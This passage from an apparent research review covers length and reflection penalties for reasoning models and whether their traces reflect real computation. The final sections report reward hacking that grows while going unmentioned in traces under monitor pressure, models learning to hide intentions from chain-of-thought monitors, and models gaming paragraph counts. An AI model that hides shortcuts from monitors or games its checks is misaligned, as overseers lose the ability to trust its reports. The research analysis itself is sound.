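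The long traces also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and surges in length. Wang and colleagues stabilized training by changing the prompt and raising the length cap in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

Their final recipe trained the model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, and then on 20 billion more in three versions: one with long traces, one with short solutions, and one with both. That is over 25,000 times as much text as Gandhi and colleagues' rewritten mathematics set. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long traces performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two were slightly behind.

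Before reinforcement learning, though, the long-trace version averaged 23.5% on four core tests, the lowest of the three. Jin and colleagues' behavior-primed Qwen likewise trailed the models primed on random or correct traces until reinforcement learning began. As with backtracking on Countdown, a test given before reinforcement learning would have favored the wrong starting model.

*OctoThinker* gives the priming hypothesis only limited support. The first 200 billion tokens, which were not selected for reflection, had already raised the average from 10.6% to 21.7%. Llama seems to have lacked mathematical knowledge as well as useful reasoning behaviors. And as with DeepSeek's distilled models, the benefit of R1's traces can't be attributed to reflection alone.

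In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this kind of confusion by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem is a network of arithmetic operations told as a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school.

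In one experiment, pretraining covered problems of up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in a new one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the new setting if that setting had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there.

This supports the mechanism behind priming, because reinforcement learning built on the model's rare exposure to basic arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting and failed when the model had almost no such exposure. But the experiment didn't vary checking or backtracking, so it can't show that those behaviors work the same way.

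Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, mostly mid-training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On much harder problems, using most of the budget for reinforcement learning worked better, and combining the two methods beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

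In a further experiment, they rewarded correct intermediate steps, which raised accuracy on harder problems by 4 to 5%. They checked each step against a known solution, whereas Jin and colleagues had given a bonus when a behavior appeared.

### A catalog of 28 elements

These studies each chose a handful of behaviors. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) drew a list of 28 elements from research on human thinking. The elements fall into four groups: basic requirements, such as logical coherence; self-monitoring, such as knowing what one doesn't know; ways of organizing knowledge, such as by cause or hierarchy; and operations, which include verification, backtracking and backward chaining. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element occurred in 171,485 traces from 17 models. They also collected 54 human traces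 by recording people thinking aloud.

To find out which elements went with correct answers, Kargupta and colleagues used variants of pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(element and success) / (P(element) × P(success)) ]

The score is zero if an element is equally common in successful traces and in traces overall. Average scores were low on well-defined problems such as calculations (0.05) and higher on open-ended ones such as dilemmas (0.22). A wider range of elements was associated with success on the open-ended problems, but the models used a narrower range on them. Fitting a problem to knowledge of its subject was much more strongly associated with success than logical coherence was (0.30 versus 0.10).

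These are correlations, and the measure favors rare elements. The ratio inside the logarithm can't exceed 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for an element that appears in 95% of traces, but it can reach 5 for one that appears in 20%. Logical coherence appeared in nearly all traces, and backtracking appeared in more than 80% of most models' traces, so neither could score high, however useful it was. Elements appear less often on open-ended problems, which also leaves more room for high scores there.

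Kargupta and colleagues also examined 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models. Of these, 60% covered splitting a problem into parts, 16% covered self-awareness and only 8% covered backward chaining. They conclude that researchers concentrate on behaviors that are easy to quantify. The percentages may be imprecise because Kargupta and colleagues found many of the papers by searching for each behavior by name. Still, the priming studies fit the pattern, since they focus mostly on backtracking and verification.

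Finally, they turned the sequences of elements most associated with success into prompts that guide a model through a problem. The largest relative gain in accuracy was 66.7%, for a distilled R1 model on diagnosis problems, but the same model did slightly worse on average across problem types. Average changes for the 11 models ranged from a 22.5% gain to a 52.6% loss, and the weakest models lost the most. Every model's accuracy fell to zero on design problems, which the researchers left out of the averages.

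The way the test problems were chosen could produce much of this pattern even without the prompts. For each model and problem type, the test used about 50 problems, half of which the model had previously gotten right and half wrong. Suppose a strong model has an 80% chance of solving each problem. On a second try, it would solve about 40 of the 50 instead of 25, an apparent gain of 60%. A weak model with a 20% chance would solve about 10, an apparent loss of 60%. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Only a second run without the prompts could show how much of the gain came from them.

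## Mid-2025 to 2026: penalties aimed at particular behaviors

Total-length penalties treat all tokens alike, so in mid-2025 researchers began to penalize only particular behaviors in reasoning traces that they considered wasteful, such as checking an answer that was already right. Several of these methods shortened responses by a third or more with little or no loss of accuracy. But good total-length penalties can do the same, and the few comparisons at similar lengths show at most a modest advantage for targeted penalties.

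### Checking an answer that is already right

In June 2025, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much of a trace comes before the model first writes the correct answer. Over five mathematics tests, this share averaged 57.5% for Qwen3-32B and 65.3% for R1, with two other models in between. Roughly 35 to 43% of the thinking therefore came after the answer. (The May 2026 study of redundancy found larger shares because it forced models to answer early instead of waiting for them to write the answer themselves.)

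To locate the answer automatically, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark it in 5,000 traces and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the results. During reinforcement learning, this extractor cuts the thinking off after the first correct answer, and a version of GRPO trains on the shortened response. The text it removes gets no training signal at all. Correct responses earn a reward for overall brevity, and the marker that ends the thinking earns its own bonus:

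bonus = 1 − (thinking kept / original thinking)

If a response is correct but its thinking never contains the answer, the marker gets −1 instead, which discourages stopping too early.

Across seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's responses became 46% shorter, and its accuracy fell by 1.8% in relative terms. Fine-tuning on traces cut at the same point, without reinforcement learning, worked much worse. On GPQA Diamond, it lowered the model's accuracy from 46.6% to 39.8% and made its responses longer.

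A year later, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked how the habit developed during training in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and format only, as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. A program read each trace sentence by sentence and marked the first sentence at which it could extract the correct answer. As training went on, words that signal checking became more common before and after that point.

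The checking before the answer may well have been useful. In an AIME problem about how long a walk takes, the model at first worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but gave the wrong number of minutes. Later in training, it converted the time correctly and answered 204. Later still, it answered 204, verified the result, and repeated the answer.

Wei and colleagues also compared rollouts for the same question and found that correct ones repeated their final answer more often than wrong ones. GRPO could therefore increase the repetition even if it never helped the model answer correctly.

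Their method, Dynamic Rollout Editing, makes a shorter copy of such a rollout. The first mention of the answer may fall in the middle of a calculation, so the software adds "Final Answer" after that sentence and lets the model finish. If the model gives the correct answer and ends its thinking, the software cuts the reasoning there. Otherwise, it tries the next sentence. After the cut, the model rewrites its final response, and the edit counts only if that response is also correct. Edited copies score 1, correct rollouts without an edit score 0, and wrong ones score −1.

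### A ten-sentence trace

The following invented trace answers "How many divisors does 72 have?" The answer, 12, appears in the fourth sentence. To keep the numbers simple, each method uses a group of two responses. For the total-length penalty, the other response is also correct but is shorter and uses a different approach. For the post-answer edit, the other response is the edited copy. The table shows the advantage each sentence of the original trace receives.

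| Sentence | Total-length penalty | Post-answer edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I need to count the divisors of 72. | −1 | 0 |
| 2. 72 = 2³ × 3². | −1 | 0 |
| 3. A divisor can use 0 to 3 twos and 0 to 2 threes. | −1 | 0 |
| 4. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 divisors. | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Wait, let me check the factorization. | −1 | −1 |
| 6. 8 × 9 = 72, so it's right. | −1 | −1 |
| 7. Alternatively, list them: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24, 36, 72. | −1 | −1 |
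| 8. That's 12 as well. | −1 | −1 |
| 9. Hmm, did I miss any? | −1 | −1 |
| 10. No, so the answer is 12. | −1 | −1 |

The total-length penalty discourages the whole solution, including the four sentences that solved the problem, though averaging over many rollouts would partly offset this.

With the post-answer edit, the first four sentences appear in both responses. Wei and colleagues exclude them from the original's training loss, which is why they have zeros there. The edited copy gets an advantage of +1, so training on it reinforces them. When the researchers removed the exclusion, thinking before the answer shrank the most and accuracy later dropped, which is good evidence that it matters which tokens are penalized.

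Cheng and colleagues' method would drop sentences 5 to 10 from training. If the sentences were equally long, the bonus for the marker after sentence 4 would be 0.6.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on three Qwen3 reasoning models, averaging over three years of AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 → 12,545 | 71.8% → 72.3% |
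| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 → 10,572 | 63.6% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 → 10,979 | 80.8% → 79.8% |

On a sample of AIME problems, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer, as intended.

### Counting reflection words

Other methods penalize reflection wherever it occurs. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, counted how often 13 words and phrases, including "wait", "but", "check" and "hmm", appeared in the traces of two distilled R1 models. The counts were higher on harder tests. On AIME, wrong responses contained more of these words than correct ones, and accuracy fell as the count rose.

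As with length, this correlation is weak evidence that reflection causes errors. Yu and colleagues nonetheless put the count into the reward:

reward = correct × [1 − a × σ(reflection) − (0.2 − a) × σ(length)]

As in Arora and Zanette's penalty, σ scales each quantity to between 0 and 1 relative to the correct responses to the same question. The weight a is 0.05 for responses with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 for more than 80. A correct response with average length and an average count therefore receives a reward of 0.9, and none receives less than 0.8.

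Yu and colleagues describe this as permitting more reflection on complex problems. The formula does nearly the opposite, since the weight on reflection rises with the number of reflection words. The formula also uses the count from each response, so two answers can imply different difficulties for the same question.

On five mathematics tests, the smaller model's responses became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The 7-billion-weight model's responses became 35% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. With GRPO instead of the chosen algorithm, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, much as Arora and Zanette had found with their length penalty.

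The detector detects particular words, but the penalty still applies to the whole response. In the ten-sentence trace, the detector would count "wait", "check", "alternatively" and "hmm" in sentences 5, 7 and 9, and the penalty would lower the reward for all ten sentences.

### Counting steps and measuring progress

The same is true of Step Pruner, from Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*. They were reacting to a failure of token penalties. A method called ShorterBetter, which penalizes responses longer than the shortest correct one, had eventually trained a model to leave its thinking section empty, and accuracy had suffered. Wu and colleagues instead count paragraphs, treating each as one step:

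reward = correct − 0.01 × (paragraphs − fewest paragraphs in a correct response)

Wrong responses can lose reward for extra paragraphs but gain nothing for brevity, and training skips questions that the model never answers correctly.

On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's token use fell from 4,053 to 1,353, while its accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.0%. On AIME 2024, it used 70% fewer tokens and got one fewer problem right. Gemini 2.5 labeled a smaller share of its sentences as exploring alternatives or checking earlier work, and a larger share as doing calculations or advancing the solution.

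Counting paragraphs doesn't show which steps are useful. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how useful each step is. They split each trace into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, calculated the log of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A step's gain is the increase in this log probability from the previous step. Only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5.

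If a correct response is longer than the median correct response to the same question, it receives a total penalty of

P = (length − median) / median

and each step takes a share of P proportional to exp(−gain/τ), where τ controls how unevenly the penalty is spread. For a response 50% longer than the median, P is 0.5. If it has two steps with gains of 0 and 1, and τ is 1, the first loses about 0.37 and the second about 0.13. Steps that raise the probability of the answer above its previous best also earn a reward for doing so.

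The targeting is less precise than this suggests. Each token's training signal is the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later steps, so a penalty on the last step also lowers the signal for the first. The method would also treat a step as waste if it ruled out a tempting wrong approach without making the right answer more probable.

On five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's token use fell from 8,283 to 4,072, while its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version used 64% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose 5.7 percentage points.

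### Switching ideas too soon

Traces can also suggest that a model gives up on good ideas too early. Wang, Liu and colleagues called this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025). On AIME 2024, wrong responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 were on average 225% longer than correct ones and contained 418% more switches between ideas. That implies each idea got about 37% less text in wrong responses, so greater length alone doesn't explain the extra switching.

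To find the switches, Wang and colleagues collected phrases such as "alternatively" by hand, then had Llama-3.3-70B decide whether each one marked a real change of approach. Two distilled R1 models, which were given the correct answer, judged whether each idea could have led to it. The underthinking score for a wrong response is

score = 1 − (tokens through the first promising idea / all tokens)

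In one response, QwQ tried 25 ideas over 7,681 tokens. The judges considered the first idea, which ended after 411 tokens, good enough to solve the problem, so the score is 94.6%.

Wang and colleagues report that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising idea. The judges' errors could account for much of this figure. In a validation test, the judges correctly rejected 81.8% of wrong ideas and accepted the other 18.2%. If those errors were independent, a response with 25 wrong ideas would have a 99% chance of containing at least one that the judges called promising (1 − 0.818^25).

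*SmartSwitch* (2025) uses a simpler criterion, counting any idea that a model drops within 100 tokens. On MATH-500, these early switches were more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. This criterion avoids the judging problem, but it also counts ideas that the model was right to drop quickly.

A better test is to discourage switching and see whether accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues did this during decoding, without changing the model's weights. Their method subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of words that introduce a new idea, for a set number of tokens after each idea begins. Subtracting 3, for example, cuts the odds of choosing such a word about 20-fold.

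The researchers tried 20 combinations of penalty strength and duration on 60 problems from AIME 2022 and 2023. Accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% and was highest when they subtracted 3 for 600 tokens. They report that the penalty improved QwQ's accuracy on all their test sets. This improvement supports their diagnosis better than the judges' labels do, though it doesn't show that penalizing switches in reinforcement learning would also work.

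### Does targeting beat a total-length penalty?

A fair comparison has to bring both methods to about the same response length, because accuracy usually falls as compression increases. Wei and colleagues didn't do this. Their version of Kimi's length penalty shortened responses by only 2 to 6%. They stopped training with it after 100 steps, but trained their own method until its responses were shorter than a set target.

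Wu and colleagues' comparison has the opposite problem, because their token penalty was probably much harsher than their paragraph penalty. The token penalty was 0.001 per token and the paragraph penalty was 0.01 per paragraph, so the two are equally strong only if paragraphs average 10 tokens. The token penalty cut MATH500 responses to 598 tokens and accuracy to 64.2%.

The table shows four closer comparisons. LASER and its variant LASER-D reward brevity over the whole response and adapt the reward during training. "Even penalty" is Li and colleagues' method with the length penalty divided equally among steps.

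| Comparison | Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: post-answer bonus alone or length reward alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25% shorter, accuracy down 1.8% | 27% shorter, accuracy up 0.3% |
| Yu and colleagues or LASER | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35% shorter, up 2.7 points | 34% shorter, up 2.0 points |
| Li and colleagues or LASER-D | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,072 tokens, 66.8% | 4,573 tokens, 66.7% |
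| Li and colleagues or even penalty | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,486 tokens, 53.4% | 4,676 tokens, 53.4% |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the untargeted length reward produced higher accuracy on six of the seven tests and shorter outputs on five. They conclude that the two rewards work best together, which may be true for maximum compression, but the length reward did better for the same reduction in length.

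Yu and colleagues' lead over LASER comes almost entirely from GSM8K. On the other four tests, the two methods are within a quarter of a point of each other in accuracy, and LASER's responses are 10 to 15% shorter. The results on Yu and colleagues' smaller model are more favorable to their full method, which raised accuracy by 5.8 points and shortened responses by 53%, compared with 1.4 points and 58% for the length penalty alone. But LASER raised accuracy by 4.0 points on that model and shortened responses by 39%, so much of the difference may come from the choice of length penalty.

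The strongest evidence for targeting is the last comparison, because only the distribution of the penalty changed. Putting more of it on low-progress steps saved another 25% of tokens at the same average accuracy. But Li and colleagues don't show whether a somewhat stronger penalty spread evenly would have reached 3,486 tokens without losing accuracy. Most of their gain in accuracy also didn't depend on the length penalty, since the model trained with the reward for progress and no length penalty already scored 52.5%, up from 47.7%.

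Training can shorten responses without any penalty in the reward. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 responses to each question and trains on eight, favoring short correct responses and long wrong ones while keeping the proportion of correct responses about the same. On the 7-billion-weight distilled R1 model, responses were 27% shorter on average than with ordinary GRPO, and accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 68.7% for GRPO. The method does not measure reflection, progress or where the answer appears.

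A well-tuned total-length method therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models with each kind of penalty at several strengths, repeat the runs, and compare accuracy at each length.

### How models get around the count

When a penalty counts a feature of the text, a model can lower the count by dropping the habit or by writing the same thing differently. Wu and colleagues saw both. Early in training, the number of paragraphs in Step Pruner's responses and their total length both fell. Later, the number of paragraphs leveled off, the paragraphs grew longer, and total length stopped falling because the model was merging several steps into one paragraph. With a penalty ten times as strong, the merging began sooner and responses ended up longer. To address this, the researchers stopped training once responses no longer got shorter.

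They defend the paragraph count by showing that it correlates with Gemini 2.5's count of reasoning steps (0.66). But they told Gemini how paragraphs were separated and to count even short ones, which probably inflated the agreement. They also measured the correlation on a model that had not yet been trained to merge paragraphs.

Word counts have a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues measure the drop in reflection with the same words they penalize, so a model that checked its work using different words would appear to have stopped checking. NoWait had already shown that a model can verify a solution without the usual words. Yu and colleagues' list also omits "maybe", although they found it among the most frequent reflection words in three other models. The large drop in total length shows that their model did more than change its vocabulary, but it doesn't show how much checking remained.

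A post-answer penalty is harder to evade because it depends on a verified answer, but a model could still do all its checking first and write the answer last. Cheng and colleagues' averages are weak evidence of this. When they used only the post-answer bonus, the share of thinking before the first answer rose from 59% to 93%, while responses on the mathematics tests shrank by about a third. By a rough calculation, the text before the answer went from 59% to 63% of the original response length, so it may have grown slightly. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, thinking before the answer became somewhat shorter, which suggests that their model wasn't delaying its answer.

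### When late checks correct errors

If sentence four of the example had said 4 + 3 = 7, the list in sentence seven would have exposed the mistake. The first correct answer would then appear in sentence eight, and a post-answer penalty would discourage only sentences nine and ten. During training, the software has the right answer, so the penalty doesn't discourage checks that correct an error.

The model doesn't have that information when it is in use. If it learns to stop at the first answer it writes, it will also stop at wrong answers it would previously have corrected. In Chen and colleagues' overthinking study, up to 8% of correct responses depended on a later solution. With Cheng and colleagues' post-answer bonus alone, accuracy fell slightly on all seven tests, as one would expect if the model lost some of these corrections. A direct test would be to count how often the model changes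 a wrong first answer to a right one before and after training.

Late checks can also cause problems. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the distilled R1 model correctly expresses a double sum as p − q, then tries a second method and gets a different result. It uses thousands of tokens to work out which result is wrong before returning to p − q. After training with their penalty, the model solves the problem in 1,479 tokens instead of 9,713 and still double-checks its steps once.

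Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, tested the effect of cutting a reasoning trace after the correct answer first appears. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct find that point in traces from the 7-billion-weight distilled R1 model, then removed the rest and made the distilled model answer. When Qwen wasn't told the correct answer, its cuts removed 24% of tokens, and average accuracy over five tests stayed at about 80%. Cutting the last 20% of the thinking regardless of content saved the same number of tokens but lowered accuracy to 74.5%, so the location of the cut in a finished trace affects accuracy.

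When the detector had access to the answer, it removed 34% of tokens, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.7% to 88.8%. The right number probably sometimes appeared before the model had settled on it. Wei and colleagues' "Final Answer" test guards against this.

Deng and colleagues also found that a reward for short responses could eliminate reflection. In one case, the trained model spent only 103 tokens thinking about a GSM8K problem, checked nothing, and made a mistake. They therefore penalized responses with too little reflection:

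penalty = min(0, density / threshold − 1)

The density is the number of words such as "wait" and "but" per token, and the threshold is the level that 80% of the training responses exceed. A response at half the threshold loses 0.5, and reflection beyond the threshold adds no reward. Words that appear close together count once, so "wait, wait, wait" counts as one "wait". The penalty, together with edits that removed text after the answer, made responses 36% shorter without lowering accuracy. The model reflected less on easy problems but about as often as before on hard ones.

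## 2025 and 2026: does the text show what the model is doing?

Penalizing the word "wait" or priming a model with backtracking makes sense only if the words correspond to something in the model's computation. The evidence is mixed. In mathematics, most of the re-checking that models write after their first answer doesn't change that answer. But answers depend on some of the text, and backtracking tends to appear in responses where the model's internal prediction shifts. Training can also weaken the link between text and computation. In one Google run where training acted directly on the written reasoning, the model increasingly took shortcuts that its reasoning left out.

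### Do re-checks change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line where the reasoning reached a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. Kang and colleagues treated the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, then recorded whether the answer had changed.

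More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer used 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These percentages understate how useful re-checking is, because a re-check can only correct a wrong answer, and most first answers were right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its accuracy averaged 80.9%, compared with 84.7% for its full responses. The later text therefore fixed about a fifth of the errors, though this figure is rough because the program that detected candidates also made mistakes. On AIME 2025, where the problems are hard, stopping at the first candidate saved 23% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 5.8 points.

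The definition also leaves out reflection that comes before the first candidate answer. If a model abandons a failing approach on line 10 and reaches its first answer on line 40, the backtracking counts as ordinary reasoning. The study is therefore good evidence about how models re-check finished answers, but not about how they change approach before reaching one.

### What re-checks add to training data

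Kang and colleagues also tested whether re-checks are useful in training data. They took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times and made six data sets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set cut after the first candidate covered 6,754 questions and the set cut after the sixth covered only 3,405.

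Fine-tuning on the six-candidate set nevertheless gave results about 4 points better on average for a Llama and a Qwen model. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated solutions expose the model to more ways to approach a problem. If that is right, training on several separate solutions to each question might work just as well, without teaching the model to write thousands of extra tokens of re-checking.

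Training on examples of successful correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves either. The researchers varied the share of training problems whose trace fixed a wrong answer, from none to all of them. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the models' next candidate was right only about 4 to 6% of the time, regardless of that share.

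In both models examined, reinforcement learning improved the first answer much more than it improved the contribution of later reflection. The gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points for a 7-billion-weight model, and 4.6 and 0.3 points for a 32-billion-weight model. Liu and colleagues had called much of the reflection in base models superficial, and these results suggest that training does little to change that, at least for re-checks of a finished answer.

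### Changing one step at a time

Comparing answers can't show whether the model used a particular step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in a step. They then cut the trace off after that step, added "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer the model had originally given. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

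score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is (0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105. The model relies little on this step when the earlier steps already support the answer, but it can use the step when that support is gone.

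Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer. On MATH, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

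"Decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The test makes the model answer right after the step, so a step that sets up a calculation many lines later could score near zero even if the solution depends on it. This could also explain why later steps scored higher on average.

A pruning experiment partly answers this objection. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps from finished traces mostly preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. So once the rest of the trace existed, the model could usually answer without many of the low-scoring steps, but it may have needed them to write the rest.

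Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of its own pruned traces. Its responses on MATH shrank from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. That is a reduction of a third, not the 66% reported in the abstract, since 488 is about two-thirds of 732. On GSM8K, responses became 20% shorter and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

### Is the trace a kind of thought?

Kambhampati, who had criticized anthropomorphic readings of R1, has also studied the question experimentally with Karthik Valmeekam and others. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, summarizes their work. On artificial tasks, models gave correct answers after invalid or irrelevant traces, and training on corrupted traces did little harm. A trace that looks like a sensible argument is therefore weak evidence that the model reached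 its answer by that argument.

The survey also describes a study led by Vardhan Palod, from the same team, which found that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Readers may mistake a long trace on an easy but unfamiliar problem for diligence or overthinking.

Text can help a model solve a problem without being humanlike thought. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so when a problem needs more than that, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares traces to activations in that reinforcement learning usually shapes both according to whether they lead to a rewarded answer, without scoring either directly. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study in which traces were more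 faithful to the model's reasoning when the task required them.

Kambhampati's view and this reply are mostly compatible, because a model can depend on the "43" it wrote three lines earlier while the "Hmm, interesting" next to it has no effect. But the results from artificial tasks don't carry over fully to language models, where the content of a trace can matter a great deal even if its tone doesn't. Training failed when Li and colleagues randomized every digit in the traces, and when Cai and colleagues paired puzzles with reasoning about other puzzles.

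### Signals inside the model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the text of reasoning traces with what was happening inside R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They tried to predict the final answer partway through a trace by training a probe on the model's activations, by forcing the model to answer, and by having another language model read the text so far. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probe could identify the answer much earlier than the language model reading the text, while the original model kept writing as if it were undecided. On difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond, the traces looked more like genuine reasoning.

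Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such passages reflect real uncertainty. This is the best evidence that these words are meaningful, though it doesn't show that writing "wait" caused the shift. The finding doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because the model's prediction can change several times before it writes its first answer.

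Other researchers have changed the activations to see what happens to the text. A common technique is to average a layer's activations over examples with a behavior, do the same for examples without it, and subtract:

direction = average with the behavior − average without it

Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes should make the behavior more likely, and subtracting it should make it less likely. Hu and colleagues cite several studies that found directions controlling reflection. Others found separate directions for carrying out a solution, reflecting on it, and switching approach. They reduced overthinking by steering the model toward carrying out the solution. But steering worked best after the model had finished restating the problem, and steering too strongly could bring back the original behavior.

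Zhao and colleagues built such a direction from steps with high and low scores. Adding it to the activations for a check that the model had been ignoring could make the model use the check and correct an earlier error. The same words can therefore have different effects depending on the model's internal state, which a reader of the trace can't see.

The survey also covers work by Jake Ward and colleagues, who found directions for backtracking already present in base models, and by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, who argue that base models already have the basic reasoning skills and that training teaches them when to use them. Both are consistent with the reflective text that Liu and colleagues found in base models. But finding a usable direction in a base model shows only that the model represents something related to backtracking, not that it would backtrack at the right time.

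According to Hu and colleagues, models carry internal information about whether their current answer is correct, but often keep checking instead of using that information to stop. This describes overthinking more specifically than the text alone could, because it distinguishes a model that has no internal sign of being right from one that has the sign and doesn't act on it.

### Have these findings changed training?

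Probes have so far influenced training much less than reading the text has. Their most direct application is in decoding, where Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once a probe predicted its answer with high confidence. This saved up to 80% of tokens on easy questions and 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy.

Hu and colleagues list a few early uses of internal findings in reinforcement learning, including studies that used attention patterns to shape the reward or to decide which responses to sample. They call these initial successes and leave systematic use to future work. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their score as a reward but haven't tried it. They did use the score in training, by fine-tuning on traces pruned with it, but they compute it from forced answers, not activations.

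By comparison, DeepSeek had already changed its reward and training data after reading traces in 2025. Text is much easier to work with because a developer can count words in any trace without recording activations or training a probe. If the reward were based on a probe, the model might also learn to change the activations that the probe reads without changing the behavior.

### When training acted on the wording

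In October 2026, Google described a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and looked at how this affected reward hacks. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

To see how such pressure could go wrong, suppose a model writes four responses to a programming task. One solves it properly, one takes a shortcut and says so in its trace, one takes the same shortcut silently, and one fails. A response earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if a judge notices a shortcut. If the judge notices only the shortcut mentioned in the trace, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the proper solution and the silent shortcut an advantage of +1, and the admitted shortcut and the failure −1. Training therefore reinforces the silent shortcut and discourages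 admitting it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

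If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the training by the 61% drop in hacking words would therefore have called it a success, although by this estimate open hacking fell by only about 10% and total hacking rose.

Google did a comparable run after it hid the traces. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the traces caused the decline. It is less clear that this pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, since models often find more shortcuts as training continues.

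Such pressure sometimes works. Hu and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and others in which adding a trace monitor to the reward reduced reward hacking on complex tasks, but optimizing too much against the monitor risked teaching the model to hide its intentions.

Anthropic has accidentally applied training pressure to reasoning traces more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post also raises the concern that models trained on these traces could partly inherit any concealment in them. This matters for any developer who uses traces to train other models, as DeepSeek did with R1.

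### What DeepSeek's reward models judged

DeepSeek had considered part of this problem when it designed the last round of reinforcement learning for R1. For general questions, where no program can check the answer, it used trained reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary after the trace, a choice DeepSeek said would limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the trace.

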